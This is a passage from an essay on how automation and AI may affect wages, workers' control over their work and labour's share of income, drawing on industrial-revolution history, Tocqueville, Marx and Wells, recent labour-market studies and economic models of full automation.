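The record is much less clear for British workers as a whole. The best-known finding, by Robert Allen, is that real wages lagged far behind output per worker until 1840. Other series differ, depending on whose wages and whose prices they use. Acemoglu and Johnson report four estimates of real wage growth from 1770 to 1833: 8, 13, 21 and 40 percent. Even the highest shows little or no rise until well into the 1810s.

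Later work has also lowered the estimates of output growth. The American think tank ITIF (2020), using figures from Nicholas Crafts, points out that wages rose by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose by only 16 percent. On these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because output per worker did too. But the comparison stops in 1820, so it leaves out two of the decades in which Allen finds a gap.

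In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that productivity in England grew by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. They argue that wages stagnated in spite of this because rapid population growth kept increasing the number of workers competing for jobs. If they are right, the period is weaker evidence about the effects of machines than people usually suppose. It may still be relevant to AI, since a program that can do a clerk's work would compete with other clerks rather like a sudden influx of new clerks who need no wages.

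There is much less dispute that real wages then rose steadily from the middle or late 1830s through the rest of the century. Someone who began weaving in 1806 would have been near the end of their working life when the rise began.

### Why wages eventually rose

Acemoglu and Johnson do not think this later growth was automatic. They call the belief that higher productivity always raises wages the "productivity bandwagon", and argue that it confuses two kinds of productivity. *Average* productivity is output divided by the number of workers. *Marginal* productivity is what one more worker would add, which is what an employer will pay for. If a weaving shed with two attendants turns out as much cloth as fifty handloom weavers, its average productivity is 25 times theirs, but a third attendant may add nothing.

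Machines that take over one trade can still raise the demand for labour in trades that depend on it, as the spinning machines did for weavers. But Acemoglu and Johnson consider *new tasks* more powerful, meaning kinds of work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines. The railways created many of these from the 1830s, and after about 1850 manufacturers employed growing numbers of people in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) puts the same idea into a formal model. With capital and technology held fixed, automation reduces employment and labour's share of income and may reduce wages, while new tasks do the opposite. The effect on workers then depends on whether automation or the creation of new tasks moves faster.

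AI makes this race harder to predict, because new tasks help workers only if people are better at them than machines. Railways created jobs that trains could not do, such as selling tickets, but an AI model may be able to do many of the new jobs that AI creates, perhaps as soon as someone thinks of them.

Acemoglu and Johnson also point out that pay and conditions improved in the later nineteenth century as the vote spread and trade unions became stronger. In their view, employers and inventors can choose whether to direct AI toward replacing people or toward giving them better information for their own decisions, and the balance of power affects that choice.

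The evidence that new tasks raised wages is better than the evidence that bargaining power did. Wages started to rise in the 1830s, when railways were beginning to create new work but hardly any workers could vote. Large numbers of working men got the vote only in 1867. Bargaining power may well explain how much wages grew later, but it can't easily explain why they began to grow. New tasks, the vote and unions spread through the same country over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

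Acemoglu and Johnson cite recent studies finding that industrial robots and office software reduced the earnings of Americans who had specialised in the tasks these technologies took over. They note that the real wages of many less educated workers have fallen since 1980, but say that automation's overall effect is still debated.

### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

Researchers can now follow the effects of a new technology month by month, which nobody could do for the weavers. So far they have found little change in overall employment or pay, though young people may be an exception.

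*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) matched survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including software developers, teachers and journalists. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time. The surveys were done in 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used AI to help with their work and few employers could hand whole jobs to it.

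In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The fall was concentrated in work where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, with little sign of it where they use AI as an assistant. Pay had barely changed.

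Part of this decline may have come from the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and from technology companies that stopped hiring after taking on too many people during the pandemic. The pattern remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm. This comparison cannot rule out every other reason why firms might have employed fewer junior staff in particular, so the link to AI is plausible but not certain.

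The Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the whole American workforce in October 2025. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, but the change began before ChatGPT came out. This is consistent with the Federal Reserve economists' 2026 finding of small effects on jobs. Neither result contradicts the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labour force, and if firms hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, the totals will hardly move for years.

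These results may already be out of date. The payroll data end in July 2025, and at the pace METR measured, the tasks that AI can complete have since become about sixteen times as long. Job counts can also mislead early on. In 1813, about 3,000 people wove cotton in factories and 212,000 wove it by hand, so a job count would have shown hardly any disruption, even though the hand weavers' pay had been falling for years. They were paid by the piece, and when the rate fell they kept weaving for less. Software companies rarely cut programmers' salaries but can easily stop hiring new ones, which may be why the American data show the change in jobs before pay.

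If firms are replacing beginners, experienced workers may be the first to gain besides the owners. They learned their trade in junior jobs that AI can now do, and their skills will become scarcer if fewer people can follow them. Graduates who find those jobs gone lose both a starting salary and the chance to gain experience, and that loss would not show up in the pay of senior staff for ten or twenty years.

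## Control of work passing from workers to owners

Workers who keep their jobs can still lose out to the owners of machines. They may lose their say over how to do the work, and with it the knowledge that made them hard to replace. In the nineteenth century, factory masters gained this control. Today the owners are mostly companies, and control moves from the shop floor to headquarters.

### Tocqueville's new aristocracy

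The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought that Europe and America were becoming more equal and that nothing could stop it. But in one chapter of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described how aristocracy might come back. His argument starts from the fact that goods are cheaper to make when each workman repeats a single operation all day, and cheaper still when the factory is large and has plenty of capital.

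Tocqueville wrote that "the art advances, the artisan recedes" when a workman repeats one task. A man who has spent twenty years making heads for pins becomes extremely quick at it, but he loses the general ability to apply his mind to directing the work. The law may leave every other career open to him, but he knows only one operation, so he stays in one craft and often in one town.

Tocqueville argued that large factories change the masters as well as the workers. Rich and educated people left manufacturing to poor craftsmen when it was done in small workshops, but they enter it once it needs large sums and promises large rewards. Running a big business broadens their minds, while the pin-maker's work narrows his. The master comes to resemble the administrator of an empire, and the workman needs little except physical strength, so they have less in common every day. The workman depends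 continually on the master and seems born to obey him, a relationship Tocqueville considered a form of aristocracy.

Growing equality in the rest of society makes this worse. As more people can afford a few cheap goods, demand for manufactures grows, leading to more large factories and more inequality inside them.

Tocqueville thought this aristocracy existed only in some branches of manufacturing. The poor within it rarely escaped, but the rich were always losing their fortunes or retiring, so they had no common traditions or aims and did not act together. A workman depended on masters in general but not on any particular one, and the masters wanted to use the workers rather than govern them. Tocqueville also thought that being rich often kept people out of political power in democracies. He concluded that the manufacturing aristocracy was one of the harshest that had ever existed but also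 "one of the most confined and least dangerous".

Tocqueville considered the new manufacturing aristocracy harsh because its members owed their workers nothing except wages. Landed aristocrats had felt bound by law or custom to help their servants in hard times, whereas manufacturers left their workers to public charity. He told the friends of democracy to keep watching this class, since permanent inequality, if it ever returned, would return this way. He may have stressed the danger on purpose, because he explained in the preface to the same volume that he had concentrated on the perils of equality since plenty of others would announce its blessings.

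The weakest step in Tocqueville's argument is from workers depending on owners to their doing so permanently. He gave a good reason why a pin-maker would remain a pin-maker, but none why the pin-maker's son would have to become one, as a hereditary aristocracy would require. Children who go to school before starting work can learn what the factory does not teach, and England and Wales made school compulsory in 1880.

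### Machines as a means of discipline

The Scottish chemist Andrew Ure admired factories but thought skilled workmen had too much power. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), he wrote that the more skilful a man was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he was apt to become. Manufacturers therefore aimed to replace hand skill with machinery and leave workers only tasks that required attention and quick fingers, which young people could learn fast.

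Ure's best example was the self-acting mule. A mule spun many threads at once. On the older kind, a skilled man had to control part of the motion, which the self-acting version did by itself. One factory owner near Stockport calculated that it would save him £50 a week by letting him dismiss nearly forty men, each paid about 25 shillings a week, while keeping the adolescents and children. But Ure valued the machine for more than the saving in wages. He wrote that it confirmed that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

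Ure thought all this was good for workers. He argued that the power loom left its attendant almost nothing to do and gave him steady wages and a healthy workshop, while the handloom weaver wore himself out in a damp hovel. Karl Marx, who quoted Ure at length in *Capital Volume One* (1867), enjoyed Ure's contradictions. Ure had praised science for making workers docile, and shortly afterwards was indignant that anyone should accuse it of helping the rich to harass the poor.

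Marx thought the inventions made since 1830 as weapons against strikes could fill a history. He quoted James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who brought in self-acting machine tools after long strikes by engineers in 1851. Nasmyth told a government commission that he had cut his workforce of adult men from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits.

The self-acting mule did little to help owners take control from workers. William Lazonick found in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) that British mills went on employing grown men, called minders, to run the new mules. Employers relied on the minders to recruit and supervise their younger assistants. Ure had noticed the men's manual skill but overlooked how useful their authority was to employers. The minders built one of the strongest unions in the country.

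### Skill inside the machine

Tocqueville thought the workman was weak because he could do only one thing. Marx added that machinery weakened workers by making their jobs ones that anyone could do. When a machine takes over a tool, he argued, it also takes over the skill of using it. The old ranks of specialised craftsmen disappear, and the work of the remaining machine-minders sinks to roughly the same level. Employers can then swap one person for another without stopping production. Marx quoted a pamphlet in which employers reminded factory workers that a common labourer could learn their jobs in six months.

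In notes from 1857–58, now known as *The Fragment on Machines*, Marx had described how workers' skill gets into machines. Some machines come directly from science, but most come from studying the work itself. Employers divide a craft into smaller and smaller operations, which become more mechanical until a machine can do them. What the worker used to know now belongs to whoever owns the machine, which sets his pace and can replace him. In Marx's terms, the knowledge and skill of society have been "absorbed into capital". Owners also benefit from general scientific progress without paying for it.

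Marx argued that machines make workers dependent, where hand tools had left them independent, only because someone else owns the machines. He wrote that machines would still be useful if they stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. If workers owned the machines, he thought, everyone would have more free time. The *Fragment* is a rough draft, and *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of it, describes it as out of step with most of his thought. But the claim that skill passes from worker to machine also appears in *Capital*, so it does not depend on the draft.

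### Wells's two species

In *The Time Machine* (1895), H. G. Wells imagined the gap between Tocqueville's master and workman widening over 800,000 years. His Time Traveller finds two species descended from humans. The Eloi are small, pretty and idle, and live above ground. The Morlocks are pale, live in the dark and tend machines. The Traveller theorises that they descend from capitalists and labourers. In his account, industry moved underground, as London's railways were already doing, and the workers went with it. The rich fenced off the countryside, spent longer on their education and married poor people less often. The workers had to pay rent for the air in their tunnels, and those who fell behind were suffocated.

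At first the Traveller assumes that the Eloi are still the masters, but then he realises that the Morlocks eat them. The Eloi have lived in perfect security and had no need for strength or intelligence, while the Morlocks have had to keep some practical sense to run the machinery. The Morlocks still make clothes for the Eloi, perhaps out of habit, but now raise them as cattle.

The Traveller admits that his theory may be completely wrong, and readers need not take the biology as a forecast. But the reversal is a serious objection to Tocqueville's assumption that command makes masters cleverer. Wells supposed that long comfort makes them stupid, and that real power then lies with the people who know how the machines work. If AI also ran and repaired the machines, owners of advanced AI would not need Morlocks and might escape the fate of the Eloi, but they would depend on AI that they might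 not understand.

### From the shop to headquarters

An AI system can learn a job from the records people leave while doing it, such as chats with customers, sales data and corrected drafts. The employers Marx described had to break a craft into simple operations before a machine could take it over. A company with enough records can skip that step and copy skills that the workers could not put into words.

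Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled how this could affect control. They started from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. In their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, each running a café, for example. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. How hard managers try therefore depends on what they expect to get when everyone divides the income, which depends on who owns the cafés.

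Suppose that extra effort by a manager adds *v* to what the manager and headquarters can earn together from one café. If headquarters owns both cafés and coordinates them, the effort adds *λv*, where *λ* is at least 1. If the manager owns the café, the effort also adds *αv* to what the manager could earn alone, where *α* is between 0 and 1. The model divides income by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. This rule gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager and headquarters earn together and 1/2 to what a manager earns alone. Managers therefore try harder under central ownership if

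*λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, or *λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters also puts in more effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership then produces more in total. For that to happen when *α* is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 60 percent more productive.

The condition applies only if headquarters can obtain the local knowledge. If only the manager of each café has that knowledge, a second café is useless to headquarters without that café's manager. The gain from coordination then disappears and local ownership is better, which is Hayek's case. AI changes the result by turning the knowledge into something headquarters can own.

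AI also lets headquarters keep track of more places at once. With *N* managers, and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their cafés, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For 100 cafés and the same *α*, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them and about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

The managers do not necessarily gain when total output rises, as a simpler example shows. One café and one manager have £100,000 a year to divide. Each side receives what it could earn without the other, plus half of whatever is left.

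| | Manager alone could earn | Headquarters alone could earn | Manager receives | Headquarters receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager owns the café and has the knowledge | £60,000 | £0 | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| Headquarters owns the café, manager has the knowledge | £0 | £0 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Headquarters owns the café and an AI copy of the knowledge | £0 | £80,000 | £10,000 | £90,000 |

The manager in the bottom row knows as much as before but is no longer the only one who knows it. A job offer elsewhere would set a minimum for the manager's pay, but that minimum would be low if other chains had similar AI. The manager would then depend, like Tocqueville's workman, on employers in general. Managers who expect this also have less reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes.

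### Evidence on who decides

Some businesses centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the decline of independent shops, whose share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk, so computers account for only part of this decline.

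Trucking provides a closer test. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard studied American trucks as companies began fitting them with computers that recorded how people drove. Before that, having a driver own his truck was one way to make sure he took care of it. As the computers spread, fewer drivers owned their trucks and more drove company trucks as employees. The drivers were as skilled as before, but companies could now see how they drove.

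*Algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor or rate people's work, is already common. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, published in 2025, about 90 percent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 percent on average in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. The survey counted even fairly simple scheduling programs, so these figures do not mean that software runs most workplaces. Almost two-thirds of the managers had some concern about the tools, such as not being able to follow their logic.

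Power can also shift to staff below the top. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) describes a police force that found the results of its prediction software hard to understand. The force assigned some staff to explain the results to police managers, and those staff ended up guiding how officers worked in the field.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. In a franchise, much of the hard-won knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while the local manager mostly follows a manual. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He thinks wide access to AI is likely, since 40 percent of American adults under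 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge may move outwards, but expect the gains from coordination to favour the centre wherever local businesses depend heavily on one another.

Earlier technology moved some decisions toward workers and others away from them. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) compared manufacturers in Europe and the United States. It found that workers and plant managers had more freedom to decide where tools gave them better information, and less where company networks made it easier to ask headquarters. AI both informs people and connects them to headquarters, so the technology alone does not determine who decides. Most people are employees, and an employee who receives an AI forecast as an instruction cannot ignore it,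 as a restaurant owner who bought the same forecast could.

### Learning from the best workers

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who did not have it yet. Among 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and the quality of their work improved. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 working paper found a slightly lower average gain, and a gain of 34 percent for novices and less skilled agents. Staff who had the assistant were also less likely to leave.

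Many economists welcomed such findings. For decades new technology had mostly helped workers at the top (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025), so a tool that helped those at the bottom might reduce inequality and even help rebuild the middle class.

AI does not always narrow the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave an AI adviser to a random half of 640 Kenyan small-business owners. On average it made no difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15 percent or more, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. Unlike a support agent, who gets a suggested answer to a customer's question, a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. AI seems to help less with those decisions if the owner's judgment is poor.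 Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and better models might give struggling owners safer advice.

Even if AI narrows the skill gap between workers, it may not narrow the gap between workers and owners. The support assistant appears to have worked by spreading the best agents' habits to everyone else. Those agents supplied the most valuable examples and gained the least. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for such data, but they did not measure what happened to wages. If bonuses depend on outperforming colleagues, the best agents could even lose money by teaching the AI. The levelling that pleased economists also resembles what Marx described in the cotton mills. A beginner who can soon do an expert's work is better off, but the expert has become easier to replace, and the beginner will become easier to replace too.

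Employment contracts rarely deal with this, because much of what an expert knows is hard to describe and impossible to verify. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that the same problem affects training. No contract can fully pay experts for teaching beginners unwritten knowledge. A firm therefore has little reason to consider the experience beginners lose when it automates junior jobs, even though someone will probably still have to judge when the AI is wrong.

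*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a theoretical model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), describes the closest modern counterpart to Tocqueville's pin-maker. When people work out a problem for themselves, they learn about their own case and also add to general knowledge. AI that gives accurate personal advice leaves them with much less reason to make the effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still gets good advice. Beyond some point, more accurate AI makes people worse off. In such a collapse, the owners would become as ignorant as their workers, much as the Eloi did. The model relies on people to produce general knowledge, so AI that made discoveries and shared them could prevent the collapse.

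## The share of income going to capital when labour is no longer needed

A café manager whose knowledge has passed to headquarters may earn less, but someone still has to run the café. If machines could run it too, headquarters would need nobody, as Ricardo saw in 1821. The Swiss economist Sismondi, whose *Nouveaux Principes* came out in 1819, thought the harm came from dividing the products of machinery unjustly. In a passage quoted in *Functional socialism*, he wrote that "it is not the perfection of machinery that is the real calamity".

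Since then, wages have given workers a share of what machines produce. That might stop under *full automation*, when machines are plentiful and can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, without human labour.

### Hammers and hands

In December 2025 Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because the accumulation of capital used to correct itself, but will probably be right about the future, because full automation would end that correction.

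They give the example of a workshop with two carpenters, which gains a lot from its second hammer and very little from its tenth. As owners buy more hammers, each hammer earns less. Carpenters earn more, because other workshops also have idle hammers and will pay for someone to use them. Owners who keep saving therefore drive down the return on capital and push up wages. This no longer has to happen once robots can swing their own hammers. Someone with a thousand robots can add another without hiring anyone, and the new one may be worth nearly as much as the one before.

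How far the return falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily capital can stand in for labour. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists often assume that this number stays constant and write output as

*Y* = (*aKᵖ* + (1 − *a*)*Lᵖ*)¹ᐟᵖ, where *p* = (*s* − 1)/*s*.

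Here *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *s* is the elasticity, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital in production. Under competition, a machine or a worker earns what the last one hired adds to output, so

capital income ÷ labour income = (*a*/(1 − *a*)) × (*K*/*L*)ᵖ.

As capital accumulates, its share of income rises if *s* is above 1, which makes *p* positive, and falls if *s* is below 1, which makes *p* negative. If *s* is exactly 1, the share stays the same.

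Suppose capital starts with a third of income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share afterwards | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Output per worker | +43% | +115% | +196% |
| Real wage | +104% | +115% | +72% |
| Owners' total income | −80% | +115% | +444% |
| Income per unit of capital | −98% | −78% | −46% |

In the first column, the owners' combined income collapses as machines become more plentiful. In the last column, it rises more than fivefold, although each machine earns about half what it did.

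Wages rise in all three columns. In this formula, extra capital never lowers the wage, whatever the elasticity. If machines and people were perfect substitutes, accumulating capital would leave the wage unchanged. So the argument about hammers can explain why owners would take nearly everything, but not why workers would become poorer. Trammell and Patel accept this and note that wages might be very high under full automation.

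### How automation can lower wages

For wages to fall, machines have to take over work that only people could do before. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this by splitting all work into very small tasks and ranking them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a person can.) As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. A unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour at any task machines can do, and nothing at the others. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a shortage of one limits total output.

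Call the automated fraction of tasks *f*. The economy's capital is spread over that fraction, and its workers crowd into the remaining 1 − *f*. Workers are scarcer than machines, and earn more, as long as

*K*/*L* > *f*/(1 − *f*).

With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 percent. The table shows wages and output, relative to an economy with no automation, for one of Korinek and Suh's cases, in which the elasticity between tasks is only 0.2.

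| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation greatly benefits workers at first, because plentiful machines take over the automated tasks and people concentrate on the tasks that limit output. But each further step crowds people into fewer tasks and removes a larger share of the work they have left. Automating one more percentage point of tasks removes a twentieth of their work when they have 20 percent of tasks left, and a fifth when they have 5 percent left. As the automated share rises from 82 to 91 percent, the wage falls by about 85 percent while output keeps growing. After that, people and machines are interchangeable, and an hour of a person's work earns no more than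 an hour of a machine's.

Wages fall here even though the elasticity between tasks is far below 1, so a low elasticity does not protect workers from machines that can do more and more tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a different model, in which the capital share approaches 100 percent in the long run whether tasks are good or poor substitutes for one another. When they are poor substitutes, spending shifts toward tasks that are not yet automated, but automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the shift.

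The table holds capital fixed, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and more capital makes labour scarce again. How workers fare then depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this process.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
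| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks are automated |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Sudden burst | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the wage ends at about 36 percent of its starting level, while output goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. The model treats everyone as one household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so income from capital makes up for the lower wage. In an economy where many workers own no capital, the same fall in wages would take away nearly two-thirds of those workers' income, even as output grew rapidly.

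Wages could also grow for ever while labour's share of income falls toward zero. This can happen if some tasks always remain for people, but fewer each year. With the values used in the simulations, wages grow fastest when people lose 9 percent of their remaining tasks each year. When they lose 12 percent, wages still grow by 12 percent a year, but output grows by 18 percent, so labour's share shrinks. If the rate exceeds 18 percent, investment cannot keep up, and the wage drops to the floor and stays there.

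These simulations hold the general level of technology constant. If AI also does research, machines and workers may become more productive. Technology would have to become about 2.8 times as productive for the wage in the AGI scenarios to return to its starting level. That is a small increase for an economy with millions of artificial scientists, and Korinek and Suh find that wages can grow at an accelerating rate when AI does research. They add that shortages of minerals or energy would probably slow this growth eventually.

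A shortage of chips could also delay the fall. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of jobs, people keep doing them until there are enough computers to replace everyone. A company could have software that does its accountants' jobs and still employ the accountants for years. Wages decline as companies build the computers, then recover somewhat once machines have taken over those jobs and investment spreads to the rest of the economy. Workers will also lose out at different times. If AI reaches simpler work first, the pay of people who can do only that work falls to the cost of having a machine do it, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more.

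### A wage set by the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumed that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, or *compute*, and that compute grows without limit. He divided work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality, is pleasant to have, but the economy can grow without more of it.

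AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Any bottleneck left entirely to people would hold back everything else, and so become valuable enough that using compute for it would be profitable. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. Suppose compute rents for £1 a unit, and an AI system needs 20 units to do an hour of a translator's hardest work. No employer will pay her more than £20 an hour. If the economy acquires a thousand times as much compute, output also grows about a thousandfold, but she still earns £20. The rent on compute, measured in goods, does not fall, because when no bottleneck depends on people alone, each extra unit of compute adds as much output as the one before.

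More efficient software does not necessarily lower the translator's wage. If every kind of work needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much. The translator would save half as many units, each worth twice as much, so her wage would stay the same. Her wage would fall if only translation became easier to automate.

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, as countries do in trade. Restrepo agrees that people could still find paid work. Some supplementary jobs may never be automated because people do them so cheaply that compute is more useful elsewhere. But that also caps their pay, since a higher wage would make automation worthwhile. He expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, even though labour's share of income goes to zero. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulation because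 they assume a machine can match a person at every task with the same modest amount of capital. If some of what people do is very expensive to copy, the wage floor is higher.

Labour's share of income could take a long time to reach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times as much computing power as those computers. Computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace catching up would take more than 25 years. But an AI system may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, just as a calculator does for arithmetic, and companies are now buying chips much faster than before. The estimate mainly shows that inventing AGI would not by itself eliminate labour's share, because someone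 would also have to build a vast number of machines.

### What past machines can tell us

Most evidence suggests that capital has been a poor substitute for labour so far. Knoblach and colleagues (2019), cited by Trammell and Patel, reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found this result robust, at least for the United States. Direct estimates for firms and industries also support it. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as the formula predicts for an elasticity below 1.

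Two less direct observations also suggest that machines cannot yet easily replace people. First, inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. A firm with a hundred workers and a thousand equally capable robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 percent better as from making the workers 1 percent better. Second, the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for a long time. If machines could already replace people easily, they could sustain growth on their own, and each improvement in them should permanently speed it up.

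Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labour came from Britain and France. Around the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. Capital's share of income also fell, whereas a low elasticity should have raised it. The economist Matthew Rognlie replied in 2014 that the pattern reverses after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and price changes. Housing earns income for its owners but employs few people, so rising rents can increase capital's share without machines replacing workers.

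Some economists still put the elasticity above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated about 1.25 by comparing countries where machines had become cheaper at different speeds. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the effects of a given schedule of automation, lists the number as contested. It adds that combining lorries, software and power stations into a single amount of "capital" may not always make sense, in which case the economy has no stable elasticity to measure.

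The balance of evidence favours an elasticity below 1, which supports Trammell and Patel over Piketty on the past. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because the studies covered tools and machines that needed people to run them. More estimates of the same kind would not settle what happens when machines can run themselves.

### Work that people want people to do

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation requires only that buyers accept a machine-made alternative and do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine-made one becomes plentiful. Robots would not have to replace every singer or athlete, so customers' preference for a person in some work would not necessarily prevent full automation.

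Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on services that only humans provide, and machines make everything else. The machines then become able to make a hundred times as much, while the number of people stays the same. Under the earlier formula, human services end up with 92 percent of all spending if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of product is 0.5, and about 1 percent if it is 2. This elasticity depends on buyers' tastes, which engineers cannot change directly.

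The first result is an extreme case of the *Baumol effect*. The economist William Baumol noticed that live music had grown expensive compared with factory goods because a string quartet still took as many players and as much time as before. If machines could not care for small children, for example, and parents refused every substitute, childcare workers could become very well paid even if electronics were free. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share might even rise if people remained essential for a few important services.

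Restrepo doubts that demand for a human touch will last long. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a system that knows them perfectly, never tires and matches the best therapists in the world. His doubt is reasonable for medicine, since few parents would choose a kinder doctor over one more likely to cure their child. It is less convincing for activities people value because humans do them. Chess programs have beaten every grandmaster for two decades, and people still follow human championships. But only a few hundred players earn a good living from chess, and a whole workforce couldn't support itself by performing for spectators.

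Workers' income might come to depend on whether owners wanted human cooks and tutors, much as servants' income depended on Ricardo's landlords. But owners would no longer need human cooks in order to eat.

Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. They work out what a government would do if it wanted wages to grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the government leaves automation alone for about 14 years, then slows it down. Wages rise steadily instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything it could have produced. Automating the work and paying people directly would have cost less, but that would require the owners or the government to keep paying.

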